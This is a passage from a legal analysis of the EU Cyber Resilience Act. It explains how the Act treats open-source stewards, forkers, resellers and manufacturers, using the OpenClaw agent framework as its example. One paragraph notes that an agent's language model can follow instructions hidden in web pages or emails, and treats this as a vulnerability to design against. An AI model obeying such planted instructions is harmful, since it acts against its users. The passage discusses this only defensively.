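The steward category seems to have been added very late. The recitals on open source in the two July texts do not mention it, and FOSDEM's *CRA Q&A on Open Source Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act* described it as a "last-minute addition". In a discussion hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, one participant recalled that early drafts had only two categories, non-commercial contributors and manufacturers. Legislators then added stewards to cover foundations and platforms such as GitHub, which fit neither. It is unclear who first proposed the idea. The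 Eclipse Foundation had spent much of the year explaining to all three institutions how foundations work, so the idea may have come from those talks even if the wording was added at the end.

Corporate support still matters under the agreed text. If manufacturers that use a component regularly contribute to it or help to fund it, that is evidence that the component is meant for commercial products, which is one of the conditions for treating the organisation behind it as a steward. Parliament had wanted the same support to count towards treating a project as commercial, with a manufacturer's full duties. The outcome gave each side part of what it wanted, whether or not the negotiators planned it as a trade.

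The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, and most of it applies from December 11, 2027. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes the implications for open source as modest because the law essentially covers only commercial projects. It also notes that the original proposal was stricter.

### The case for making somebody answerable

The campaigners had a strong case, but so did people who worried about exempting too much. If most of the software in a product is open source, a broad exemption could leave nobody responsible for most of the product. Danti accepted that developers who earn nothing should not have to comply, but he argued that the rules had to cover commercial open source to protect the EU's security as a whole. Consumer groups were also pressing for strict rules. Two days before the deal, *The Cyber Resilience Act must include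 strong provisions* (2023), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, called on governments to make sure that products stay secure for as long as people use them.

Some of the campaigners agreed about the danger. FSFE complained that the Commission's exemption would leave out much of the software people deploy. The Open Source Initiative wrote in *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act* that excluding all open source would create a loophole for "openwashing", or using the open-source label to get benefits a product does not deserve.

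The disagreement was about which party should answer for a shared component. There is a good argument for holding the original project responsible, because its developers know the code and can fix a flaw once for everybody. Mike Milinkovich, who wrote the Eclipse Foundation's account of the deal, accepted that doing the compliance work once in the project makes more sense than repeating it in hundreds of products, but he said projects lack the resources. The seller of a product has revenue, chose to use the component and controls when customers receive the fix. The German industry federation BDI also wanted the law to cover companies that use open source commercially, which would include many German manufacturers.

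The final law puts the main duty on whoever monetises the software. A manufacturer must check the open-source components it uses and deal with flaws in the whole product, including the parts that volunteers wrote. Aertsen points out that a manufacturer that develops a fix for a component must also share it with the component's maintainers. In the invented chain, the company that sells the desktop product would have these duties, and the volunteer who wrote the flawed code would not.

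This addresses most of the worry about widely used components, because each company that sells one has to look after its own copy. People who download a free program directly from a project that nobody monetises are less protected. They may have no manufacturer to turn to, and no steward either if no organisation supports the project. The law also does not make companies pay for upstream work. The negotiators provided for voluntary security attestation programmes, which manufacturers could help to finance. Milinkovich hoped that companies would invest in the projects they rely on, but called this an "optimistic hypothesis".

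### Did the negotiators think about forks or AI agents?

EU legislators knew that people make changed copies of open-source software, since the texts from 2022 and 2023 define it partly by the right to modify and redistribute it. But they apparently did not consider what happens when someone develops a copy separately and sells it. The recitals on open source do not discuss this case. The closest passage concerns "substantial modification", and its examples are repairs and updates to a product already on the market.

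The agreed text treats a component as being on the market only if its "original manufacturer" monetises it, and it is unclear who that is when the component has been forked. Suppose a volunteer gives a component away and a forker sells a modified version to other companies. If the volunteer is the original manufacturer, the forker's sales seem to fall outside the law, which the negotiators can hardly have intended. The problem disappears if the forker is the original manufacturer of the fork, but the recital does not settle which reading is right.

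After the law had passed, an audience member at the FOSDEM session on stewards (2025) predicted that if the developers of an important project refuse any responsibility, other organisations will fork it and become stewards of their own versions. A manufacturer that wants somebody to vouch for the code could then choose among them, and the original developers could lose control of their project.

Parliament's report discusses AI mainly where the CRA overlaps with the EU's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, and it does not discuss AI agents. The CRA's security requirements still apply to agent frameworks that somebody supplies commercially, because legislators wrote them to be technology-neutral and cover any software that connects to a network.

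## What does the original project owe under the Cyber Resilience Act?

The original project often owes nothing if a volunteer publishes it and earns no money from it. A foundation that supports the project is probably an open-source software steward, which has a few duties and cannot be fined. Whoever publishes the project has a manufacturer's full duties only if they make money from it.

The tests come from the Act itself, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), and from guidance that the European Commission published on July 27, 2026. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) identifies the guidance as an annex to Commission Decision C(2026) 5252 and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can rule definitively. The Commission had explained its reasoning in a draft that March, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847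 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), which includes 21 examples about open source. The law firm Orrick's summary of the final version, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), matches the draft on who controls a project, on donations and on free editions of paid software.

### Is the code open source?

Under Article 3(48), software counts as open source only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it and its source code is openly shared. A framework under the MIT licence fails the second condition if the company behind it shows the code only to paying customers. So does a program that a contractor writes for a single client. Stefane Fermigier (2026) points out in *Cyber Resilience Act*, on the French site LinuxFr.org, that a contractor who delivers such a program under its own name is a manufacturer and gets none of the relief meant for open source.

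OpenClaw passes easily, since its code is on GitHub under the MIT licence.

### Who is responsible for it?

The Act does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source software that is not "under their responsibility". In its draft, the European Commission assigns that responsibility to whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Someone who can merge other people's fixes into OpenClaw is still only a contributor if somebody else decides what each release contains. The focus on releases makes sense because a contributor who writes a fix cannot ensure that users receive it.

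The same rule protects employers. In one of the draft's examples, developers from three companies help maintain a product that a fourth company controls and sells, and only the fourth company is its manufacturer.

### Does the publisher make money from it?

Anyone who charges for open-source software, or for some of its features, places it on the market and is its manufacturer. Indirect income can have the same effect. The Commission's draft gives the example of a free, open-source VPN app through which users can pay for extra servers. The app is commercial because its publisher uses it to sell another service. A free agent framework through which the publisher sells access to its own language models looks very similar.

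The personal data rule is harder to apply to agents than to most software. Under Recital 15, requiring users to accept the use of their personal data for anything beyond security, compatibility or interoperability is still a sign of commercial activity. The rule seems to be aimed at publishers who collect data for their own purposes, since the draft's example is a fitness app that uses people's data for targeted advertising or unrelated analytics. Read literally, it would also cover almost every personal assistant, because an agent that answers email has to process personal data to work, but the legislators can hardly have meant this. A framework that keeps the data on the user's machine should be safe. So should one that sends usage statistics to its developers, if users can switch this off, because the processing is then not a condition of use.

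The Commission treats paid support more leniently than Recital 15, which lists charging for technical support as a possible sign of commercial activity unless the price only covers costs. The Commission's test is whether people must pay to get the software. If they can download it for free and buy support or training separately, the Commission does not consider it placed on the market, and Orrick reports the same rule in the final guidance. This would have answered much of NLnet Labs' worry in 2023. But a company that makes a large profit from support is relying on the guidance, and a court could give more weight to the recital.

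The rules are more lenient for individuals. A volunteer may bundle support with the software if the price only recovers costs, and the European Commission counts reasonable living expenses as a cost, so someone can work full-time on a framework and be paid for it without becoming a manufacturer.

Accepting donations rarely means that a project's software counts as being on the market. A donation link does not show an intention to make a profit, even if the money exceeds the project's costs. The exception is a donation that works like a price. In one of the draft's examples, a publisher puts the source code online for everybody but gives ready-to-run versions, regular updates and guaranteed security fixes only to donors, so the software counts as being on the market. A maintainer who is tired of working for free might well think of this arrangement, which would give them the full duties of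 a manufacturer.

Non-profit organisations have the most freedom. The software they publish is not commercial if their structure ensures that all earnings after costs serve non-profit aims. The Commission's example is a free browser that earns money through deals with search engines. A footnote in the draft applies the same reasoning to paid versions, so a foundation could sell an edition of its framework that includes support and still be a steward.

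### Is anybody a steward?

If nobody monetises the software, an organisation may still be its steward. Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, "other than a manufacturer", whose purpose is to give systematic and sustained support to the development of particular open-source products. The products must be intended for commercial activities, and the organisation must ensure their viability.

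A steward must be a "legal person", which excludes individuals. ORC WG's *CRA FAQ* (2025), from a working group founded by the Eclipse Foundation, gave this as a provisional view while the group checked it with the Commission. The Commission's draft supports this view, stating that a free version published by an individual is outside the Act. A framework with thousands of business users can therefore lack a steward.

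Under Recital 19, support includes hosting the code, running the platform where developers work together, governing a project and steering its development. A single grant or security audit would probably not be sustained enough to qualify. The recital describes stewards as playing "a main role" in keeping the software viable, and "a" rather than "the" allows for more than one steward.

Regular contributions or funding from companies that build on the software help to show that it is intended for commercial activities.

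| Who | If nobody monetises the software | If the publisher monetises it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor without control of releases | No duties | No duties |
| Volunteer maintainer | No duties | Manufacturer |
| Foundation that gives sustained support | Steward, if the software is meant for commercial use | Still a steward if all earnings after costs serve non-profit aims |
| Company that publishes and maintains free code | Usually a steward | Manufacturer of whatever it monetises |
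| Code-hosting platform | No duties for hosting alone | Distributor only if the platform itself supplies the software commercially |

A general platform such as GitHub does not become a steward just by hosting a project's source code, even though recital 19 counts hosting as a form of support. A steward must aim to support specific products and keep them viable, and GitHub accepts almost any project without promising to keep it viable. In the draft, the Commission concludes that a public package repository has no obligations for a library that an individual developer uploads. A platform that also paid engineers to maintain a particular framework could be that framework's steward.

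### What a steward has to do

Article 24 contains three groups of duties, which OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, sets out in its playbook for stewards.

A steward must write down a cybersecurity policy in a form that others can verify. The policy must encourage the project's developers to build securely and handle vulnerabilities properly. It must cover how they document and fix vulnerabilities, and promote voluntary reporting and the sharing of vulnerability information within the open-source community. For a small project, OpenSSF reduces this to a public security file and a process for reporting vulnerabilities.

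A steward must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products, when they ask for help in reducing a risk. If an authority gives reasons for wanting the policy, the steward must provide it in a language the authority can easily understand.

The reporting duties depend on what kind of help the steward gives. The European Commission's draft distinguishes three levels:

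- An organisation that only manages a project's brand, events or donations does not have to report anything to the authorities. If it hears that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it should tell the maintainers.
- One that also provides infrastructure, such as code repositories or signing keys, must report severe security incidents that affect those systems.
- One that also provides engineers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, once it becomes aware of them.

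The Commission adds that a steward with engineers should, where appropriate, tell users about the exploited flaws. That goes slightly beyond Article 24(3), which sets out a steward's duty to inform users in connection with severe incidents on its own systems.

Article 24 does not require a steward to fix a flaw itself or to meet a deadline for fixing it. A steward does not have to carry out a manufacturer's conformity assessment, and it may not put the CE mark on the software. A foundation can meet all its duties while a serious flaw goes unfixed for months because no volunteer has time to repair it.

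As of December 2026, no steward has any duty in force under the Act. According to recital 126, reporting duties apply from September 11, 2026 and most of the Act from December 11, 2027, without distinction between manufacturers and stewards. But a steward's duty to report comes from Article 24, which applies from the later date. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) accordingly gives December 11, 2027 as the date for all steward requirements. Manufacturers' reporting duties have already begun, so a project may still hear from manufacturers that have traced an exploited flaw to its code.

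A steward that breaks these rules does not pay a fine. The European Commission's page on open source cites Article 64(10) for this exemption, which covers every infringement of the Act by a steward. Under Recital 120, member states should not impose other financial penalties on stewards either. An authority can still order corrective action under Article 52, which the steward must take.

### One company with a paid and a free edition

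Many open-source companies sell one edition of their software and give away another, often called the community edition. The Commission treats the two as different products, even if their code is almost identical. The company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and can be the steward of the free one. Orrick confirms that this position is in the final guidance. If an individual publishes both, the free edition is outside the Act.

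Fermigier argues that the Act does not support this. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which he reads as excluding any company that manufactures anything. The French text has "autre que le fabricant" ("other than the manufacturer"), which he reads as excluding only the manufacturer of the supported product. On that reading, a company could be the manufacturer of one program and the steward of another, but not both for the same program. All 24 language versions have equal legal force. He welcomes the Commission's result but objects that a non-binding document allows something that no version of the law allows.

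The strict English reading would, oddly, prevent almost every large software company from being a steward, because almost all of them manufacture something. Such a company would have no duties for a free library it did not monetise, while a small charity with a similar library would have several. Recital 19 also expressly mentions entities that develop and publish open-source software "in a business context" as possible stewards. EU courts usually settle differences between language versions by looking at a law's purpose and structure, and both favour the French wording here.

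Even the French wording supports the Commission's position only if the two editions are different products. They plausibly are if the paid edition has extra features, since Orrick reports that the final guidance treats variants with different components, configurations or functions as distinct products. This is much less obvious if the code is the same and customers pay only for a support contract that comes with it.

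A court that rejected the Commission's view would have to decide either that the company is not a steward and owes nothing for the free edition, or that the free edition is part of the company's commercial activity and carries a manufacturer's duties. The first result would leave less protection than the legislators wanted, and the second would give companies a reason to stop publishing free editions. The Commission's compromise will probably last because it avoids both problems, and authorities are likely to follow it in the meantime. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that authorities are expected to look to the guidance for a consistent reading of the rules. But the Commission can revise the guidance, so a company with identical editions can't be sure that the question is settled.

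### Is the OpenClaw Foundation a steward?

The OpenClaw foundation probably counts as an open-source software steward under the Act. It is a legal person, and OpenClaw describes its role as providing good governance and stable funding and paying the people who do the work. The announcement uses the word "steward", though in its ordinary sense rather than the Act's. The software is also clearly intended for commercial use. Microsoft builds Scout on it and contributes code to it, and companies including Siemens and Cadence use NVIDIA's NemoClaw to build engineering agents.

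Corporate donations do not make OpenClaw commercial, because the Act disregards how a project pays for its development. The foundation's status as an American charity should also help, since US tax law does not let charities distribute profits to private owners. But EU law has its own test, and an authority would look at the foundation's founding documents as well as its tax status. If those documents commit all earnings after costs to non-profit aims, the foundation could even sell services without becoming a manufacturer.

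The main difficulty is that Peter Steinberger still makes OpenClaw's technical decisions while working for OpenAI. In its test for responsibility, the Commission assumes that the same party publishes the software and controls its releases, but for OpenClaw those may be different parties.

If Steinberger controls the releases as an individual, he has no duties of his own, because he is not a legal person and apparently does not monetise the software. His control would not exempt the foundation, because the Commission's draft accepts that an organisation can be a steward even if it provides only non-technical support. The foundation does far more than provide such support, since its engineers include the project's chief architect. From December 2027, it would probably have to report actively exploited flaws.

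OpenAI could also be a steward. It supports OpenClaw with donations, computing power for running models, and work on shared improvements by Steinberger's team at OpenAI. On the Commission's reading, an organisation can be a steward of one program and the manufacturer of others. It is less certain whether OpenAI "ensures the viability" of OpenClaw now that the foundation has other donors and its own staff.

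The result could change more if Steinberger makes OpenClaw's decisions as part of his job and OpenAI can direct them. An authority might then treat OpenAI as the party responsible for the software and ask whether OpenAI uses OpenClaw to sell access to its models. If so, OpenAI could be a manufacturer. Current evidence suggests otherwise, because OpenClaw works with competing companies' models, the foundation promises to keep it independent, and OpenAI has committed to supporting that independence. But these promises are weaker evidence than a contract or bylaws would be.

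An authority would therefore want to know who owns the OpenClaw name and the accounts that publish new versions, who holds the signing keys, and who could overrule or replace Steinberger. It would also need his employment terms. The answers may well be routine, but the foundation's announcement does not include them.

A smaller problem is deciding which infrastructure incidents the foundation must report. A steward must report severe incidents that affect systems it provides for development, but GitHub, Cloudflare and other companies supply much of OpenClaw's infrastructure. An attack on GitHub itself would hardly count as an incident on the foundation's systems. It is less clear whether a takeover of the foundation's own GitHub account would count, but a cautious steward would report it.

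### How could an EU authority reach an American foundation?

The definition of a steward does not require an office in the EU, so the foundation's location does not exempt it. An authority in Germany or France can ask for the foundation's security policy and order it to correct a failing. If the foundation ignored these demands, however, the authority could not fine it, and neither Article 24 nor the rule on corrective action seems to provide a special way to compel a steward abroad. Ordering the software off the market would make little sense because it is legally not on the market, and anyone could continue to copy the code.

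The authority would have more influence over companies that sell OpenClaw-based products in the EU. Recital 34 suggests that these companies check whether each component gets regular security updates and has known vulnerabilities. An authority could ask such a company how it justified relying on a project whose steward refused to cooperate. Several of the companies that fund OpenClaw or lend it staff have large European businesses, and the foundation needs their goodwill. This pressure is indirect, and it would work less well on a foundation whose donors sold nothing in Europe.

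### Is a steward accountable if nobody can fine it?

A sceptic could say that the steward category only appears to protect the public. The foundation has to write a policy, but it does not have to fix anything, and if it breaks the rules, an authority can only order it to comply. OpenSSF explains that an organisation that stops its sustained support for a project may no longer be its steward, so a foundation that finds the duties burdensome can give up the role, perhaps when the project most needs help.

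The exemption has a reasonable defence. Stewards give away something that others sell, and a fine would take money from the people who maintain the code. A foundation might also decide that the small charitable benefit of supporting risky software isn't worth a possible fine, and the code would remain in use with nobody maintaining it. The Act reserves fines for companies that profit from the code and can pay for security work.

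A steward loses its protection from fines if it starts to monetise its software and places it on the market. It becomes a manufacturer from that point, although not for earlier versions. This gives authorities a reason to investigate whether a foundation is independent of the companies that back it.

The duties can have some effect even without fines. Users and companies can compare the project's conduct with its published policy, and researchers who find a flaw can report it to a named contact. OpenClaw already does much of this voluntarily, with its security page and hundreds of advisories. The rules will probably matter more for foundations that have never organised their security work.

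The sceptic is still right that a steward is accountable in name only if it refuses to comply, has no EU presence and does not care about its reputation. The Act's voluntary security attestation programmes could reward good stewards, but according to Fermigier, none existed in September 2026.

### The maintainer and foundation in the invented chain

The volunteer maintainer in the invented chain is an individual who publishes the framework for free, so the maintainer owes nothing under the Act, and even the fix on day 0 was voluntary. Accepting donations would not change this, but reserving security fixes for donors would make the maintainer a manufacturer. If the maintainer set up a company to run the project, the company could become a steward, even if the maintainer kept doing the same work.

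The foundation is a steward if it supports the project on a sustained basis and expects businesses to use the code. A steward needs a security policy and must cooperate with authorities. If the foundation only handles money and branding, it has no reporting duties. If it employs engineers who work on the framework, it must report actively exploited flaws once it learns of them. An agent accidentally deleting the customer's files would not by itself trigger a report, because a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it. If the events take place before December 11, 2027, the foundation has no duties under the Act.

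Neither the maintainer nor the foundation owes anything for the fork. They do not publish it, and they cannot decide what it contains or when it gets a fix. Steward status applies to each project separately, so the foundation would be the fork's steward only if it supported the fork as well. The foundation's policy must promote sharing information about flaws, and a public advisory on day 0 would serve that purpose, but the foundation does not have to find every fork and warn its developers.

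## When does a forker or reseller become the responsible manufacturer?

A forker or reseller usually becomes the manufacturer when they supply the software commercially under their own name, even if they have not changed the code. A company that sells a renamed copy of OpenClaw has the same duties under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) as a company that wrote its own framework. It cannot pass those duties back to the upstream volunteers or foundation.

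### Three routes to the same duties

The rules are in three articles of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024).

Under the ordinary definition in Article 3(13), a manufacturer develops a product, or has somebody else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark, "whether for payment, monetisation or free of charge". This includes a company that gives away a desktop agent to sell subscriptions, but not hobbyists, because the Act covers only commercial supply.

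Under Article 21, importers and distributors take on a manufacturer's duties if they put a product on the market under their own name or substantially modify one that is already there. An importer is based in the EU and puts a product on the market there under the name of somebody outside the EU. A distributor passes a product on without affecting its properties. Both normally have lighter duties, mainly to check that the manufacturer has complied.

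Article 22 applies to anyone else who substantially modifies a product and makes it available on the market. Their duties cover only the part the change affects, or the whole product if the change affects its overall security.

A company that develops a fork and sells it under a new name is a manufacturer under Article 3(13). A company that changes only the logo is harder to classify, because it neither developed the software nor had anyone else develop it. If it is not a manufacturer, it is presumably a distributor, and Article 21 gives it a manufacturer's duties because it uses its own name. The European Commission avoids this difficulty in its draft guidance by describing a manufacturer as whoever supplies a product commercially under its own name.

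A reseller may be worse off keeping the original name than using its own. Suppose a German company sells unmodified copies of OpenClaw under that name. It looks like an importer, which must make sure that the manufacturer has assessed the product and that it carries the CE mark. The OpenClaw foundation is probably a steward, and stewards may not use the CE mark. If this reading is right, the company cannot lawfully sell the copies as an importer once the Act fully applies. It would have to put its own name on them and do the assessment itself, or let customers download OpenClaw for free and charge only for support.

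The choice of route may also affect when reporting duties begin. Manufacturers' reporting duties under Article 14 began on September 11, 2026, but Articles 21 and 22 apply only from December 11, 2027. A company that only rebrands a product could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until then. An authority would probably answer that the company is already a manufacturer under Article 3(13), as the Commission's description suggests.

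### Can anyone substantially modify code that was never on the market?

Article 3(30) defines a substantial modification as a change to a product "following its placing on the market". The change must also affect the product's compliance with the security requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. A volunteer who publishes a framework and earns nothing from it has not placed it on the market. On a literal reading of the definition, a fork of that framework cannot be a substantial modification, however much the forker changes, and Article 22 does not apply.

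One paragraph of the Commission's draft suggests a broader reading. Under that paragraph, a company that offers support for someone else's open-source software does not place it on the market unless it substantially modifies the software "in accordance with Article 22". The paragraph does not require the software to be on the market already. But it could refer only to open-source software that its publisher sells, so it is weak evidence against the wording of the definition.

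Article 3(13) applies to anyone who sells a fork under a new name, whether or not Article 22 does, and it makes them responsible for more. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that the Commission's final guidance separates modification from integration. Someone who assembles components into a new product and markets it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if they bought or adapted the components. A forker who does this is therefore responsible for more than their own changes. This makes sense because Article 22 can limit a modifier's duties only if an original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest, and a volunteer's framework has no such manufacturer.

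In the draft, the Commission also takes the "original manufacturer" of a component in recital 18 to mean the person who publishes it. On that reading, a forker who publishes and sells a fork is its original manufacturer, and is not exempt just because the original volunteer charges nothing.

A consultant who rewrites part of OpenClaw for a customer, charges for the result and leaves OpenClaw's name on it may not count as a manufacturer. The consultant does not obviously market the software under their own name, and on the literal reading they have not substantially modified it either. The broader reading of Article 22 would make the consultant the manufacturer. A court might well prefer that reading, since the customer would otherwise have paid for altered software that nobody had to keep secure.

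Article 22 matters more when the original is already a commercial product. Thomas Murray notes that whether a change is a substantial modification depends on its effect on risk, not its size. A new setting that lets an agent accept connections from the internet could therefore count, even if it takes one line of code. In one of the Commission's examples, a dashboard that only displayed data from machines is substantially modified when it gains the ability to control them. Giving a chatbot access to the command line looks very similar.

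Manufacturers have to apply the same test to their own updates, because a substantially modified version needs a new assessment. Ordinary security fixes usually don't count as substantial modifications. But Addleshaw Goddard reports that even a security update can be substantial if it creates unforeseen risks, for instance by adding an interface that outsiders can reach. A company that regularly adopts new versions of OpenClaw will have to check what each one changes besides the security fixes. It can reduce this work by covering planned features in its original risk assessment. In another of the Commission's examples, the developer of a messaging app does this before adding group chats.

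### Five cases

| Case | Status under the CRA | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An individual's free hobby fork | No duties | Nobody supplies it commercially |
| A company's free fork | Often a steward; a manufacturer if the fork helps to sell something else | Depends on monetisation and support |
| A paid rebrand with unchanged code | Manufacturer of the whole product | The company uses its own name |
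| A paid product that bundles the upstream runtime | Manufacturer of the whole product | The company has made a new product from components |
| A paid custom version for one client | Usually the manufacturer of what it delivers | Supplying one customer is enough |

A hobbyist who forks a framework is in the same position as a volunteer who starts one, regardless of the number of users or the quality of the changes.

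A company's free fork falls under the same rules as any other free software it publishes, so charging for a connection to its own language models could make the company a manufacturer. A company that keeps the fork for its own staff should not be a manufacturer, because it doesn't supply the fork to anyone else.

The paid rebrand is the cheapest product to make but may be the hardest to keep compliant, because the company selling it has all of a manufacturer's duties and may employ nobody who has read the code. The company could hire the upstream developers to help, but that would not make them responsible for the rebranded product.

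A company that bundles OpenClaw with its own interface must make the whole product secure, including the OpenClaw part, but Orrick reports that this does not make the company responsible for OpenClaw's compliance as a separate component. OpenSSF's *CRA Readiness Guide for Maintainers and Developers* explains that a component's legal status depends only on whether its own publisher places it on the market. OpenClaw's maintainers therefore take on no duties when Microsoft or Tencent ships their code.

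Selling to a single client does not exempt a developer from a manufacturer's responsibilities. In one of the draft's examples, a company licenses source code that a customer must adapt and compile for its internal platform. The company is responsible for the code it wrote, but not for the customer's adaptations. For a tailor-made product, Annex I of the Act, as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, lets a manufacturer and a business customer agree to depart from secure default settings and to charge for security updates that would otherwise be free. They cannot agree to leave flaws unaddressed. A contractor who only installs unmodified open-source software on the client's server is not a manufacturer.

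Article 4(3) permits the release of unfinished software that does not comply, but only for a limited testing period and with a visible warning. NVIDIA offers NemoClaw as an early preview, and Microsoft describes Scout as experimental, but neither company could rely on such a label indefinitely while customers used the product for ordinary work.

### What a manufacturer has to do

Most of these duties begin on December 11, 2027. Before putting a product on the market, the manufacturer must assess its security risks based on how and where people will use it. A company cannot adopt the upstream project's assumptions without checking that they fit its own product. For example, OpenClaw's maintainers design for one trusted person per agent, so a company that sells the same code as a shared office assistant must consider the risk that one employee will use it to read another's files.

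An agent's language model can also follow instructions hidden in a web page or an email as if the user had given them. The Act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include this. Orrick reports that manufacturers do not have to eliminate all risk, but may have to change a product's design, functions or purpose if they cannot reduce a risk enough. For example, an agent might have to ask the user before sending a message or deleting a file.

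The manufacturer must also exercise due diligence on components under Article 13(5), including free ones whose developers have no duties. Recital 34 suggests checking a component's update history, known flaws and CE mark, or running extra tests, and the manufacturer may choose among these according to the risk. The CE mark will rarely help with open-source frameworks. Public databases can miss forks, so a careful company would also search for flaws in the original.

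A product must not have known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market. A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it under practical conditions. An advisory about a feature that the company has removed should therefore not count, but someone still has to read the advisory to find that out.

After that, the manufacturer must deal with flaws throughout the support period, which is at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Before they buy, customers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. OpenClaw is young, and the upstream project could close or change completely during the support period, in which case the manufacturer would have to continue support alone.

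Article 13(10) lets a manufacturer fix only the latest version if customers can move to it for free and do not have to pay to adapt their equipment. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a substantial modification does not automatically restart the support period, but the manufacturer must reconsider how long that period should be.

Security updates should arrive without delay and, where technically feasible, separately from new features. Consumer products should normally install them automatically and let users opt out. OpenClaw's long-term-support version could help keep security updates separate from new features.

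The manufacturer also needs a software bill of materials. Annex I requires it to cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, meaning the components the product uses directly. If a desktop product uses a fork of OpenClaw, the minimum list might name the fork and leave out OpenClaw itself. That would comply but make inherited flaws harder to find. The manufacturer does not have to publish the list, although authorities can ask for it.

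Finally, the manufacturer must document all this, sign a declaration that the product complies, and add the CE mark. It must also give users a contact point that is not purely automated, so a company that sells AI agents cannot rely on an agent alone to handle security complaints.

A manufacturer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When setting the fine, authorities must consider the company's size and any fines it has already received elsewhere for the same failing. They can also order a dangerous product off the market, which may worry a small seller more than a fine.

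Products released before the deadline face fewer duties. Under the Commission's draft, every downloaded copy of a version counts as placed on the market on the day the manufacturer first offered that version. A company that releases an agent in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version in 2028 without most of these duties. If it later makes a substantial modification, only the modified part must comply, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group that had asked for this clarification. Some companies may rush out a release in late 2027 for this reason.

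### Reporting within 24 hours

The reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, and cover products already on the market. A manufacturer must report both flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the product's security. An incident is severe if, for example, it harms the product's ability to protect important data or could put malicious code on a user's system.

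| Deadline | Actively exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Early warning | Early warning, including whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious or unlawful act |
| 72 hours after it becomes aware | General details of the flaw and the attack, and any protective measures | Initial assessment and any protective measures |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month after the 72-hour report |

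The reports go through a single online platform to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a national response team. A company without an EU base reports to the team in the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, of its main importer, distributor or group of users. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what has happened and how they can protect themselves. If it does not do this in time, the national team may.

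The reporting period starts when the manufacturer has reasonable certainty after a prompt initial assessment, according to Thomas Murray. An unconfirmed complaint on a forum should not be enough to start it, but the company cannot leave the complaint unread for a month. Addleshaw Goddard adds that the reporting duty continues after the support period ends, so a company that has stopped fixing an old agent still has to report attacks on it.

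Authorities cannot fine microenterprises and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline for the early warning. These are broadly firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. They must still send the warning, and the exemption does not cover the later reports. A small subsidiary may not qualify, because the calculation can include the staff and turnover of linked companies. National teams must also offer a helpdesk, and assessment bodies must reduce their fees for smaller firms.

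It is doubtful whether anyone can be fined under the Act before December 2027, because Recital 126's list of rules that apply early does not include the rules on fines. ENISA must analyse the reports every two years, and its first analysis is due by September 2028.

### When the flaw is in a dependency

Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in ordinary OpenClaw installations, and a company's desktop product contains the same code. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance requires the company to report the flaw to the authorities only if attackers have exploited it in the company's own product. Otherwise, reporting is voluntary.

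This prevents hundreds of companies from reporting the same attack, but it could mean that nobody has to report it. The upstream volunteers have no duty to report, a steward's duty does not begin until December 2027, and each company may correctly conclude that its own customers are safe so far. The authorities would then depend on voluntary reports for the warning that would help those companies most.

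The company must still fix the flaw in its product. Article 13(6) also requires it to report the flaw to whoever maintains the component and to share any fix it has written. A 2024 message on an Eclipse Foundation mailing list calls the duty to share fixes "GPL-like", after a licence that requires people who distribute modified software to share their source code. The MIT licence has no such condition, so the CRA adds a requirement that OpenClaw's developers did not ask for. But the duty covers only security fixes, and the manufacturer does not have to publish them.

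Huehn's *Answers to questions about upstreaming patches* quotes several limits from the Commission's draft. The manufacturer should share the fix on terms compatible with the component's licence, but does not have to persuade the maintainer to accept it. It has no duty to report if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if the manufacturer has forked the component and no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or fixes. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance keeps these exceptions and adds one for flaws the maintainer already knows about. Manufacturers should also use a project's own reporting channel if it has one. OpenClaw's maintainers, who already have many invalid reports to sort through, will probably welcome both changes.

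A company that builds on a fork must report a flaw in the component to the forker, who maintains it, but the report can still stop there. The Act doesn't require hobbyist forkers, or commercial forkers that no longer rely on upstream, to pass it on. The original maintainer and everyone else who uses the original code may then never hear about the flaw.

### Could an agent be an "important" product?

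The Act has stricter assessment rules for the "important" products in Annex III. The lower class of these products includes browsers, password managers, operating systems and "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". The higher class includes container runtimes, which isolate programs from the rest of a computer, and firewalls.

The virtual assistant category is the closest match for an agent like OpenClaw. Whether a product belongs in the category depends only on its core functionality, which Orrick reports depends partly on its promotional materials and technical documentation. An agent that a company sells for office work probably falls outside the category, even if a user could make it control the lights. The same code advertised as a home assistant could fall inside it, so two products built on OpenClaw may need different assessments.

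A product that contains an important product, such as an agent with a built-in browser, does not automatically become an important product itself. But Orrick also reports that modules count as separate products if customers can buy or license them separately. A tool that confines agents, such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, might therefore need its own classification if NVIDIA supplied it separately on commercial terms.

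The manufacturer of an ordinary product can do the assessment itself. The manufacturer of an important product in the lower class can do so only if it fully applies suitable official standards or certification schemes. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment, as manufacturers of products in the higher class generally do.

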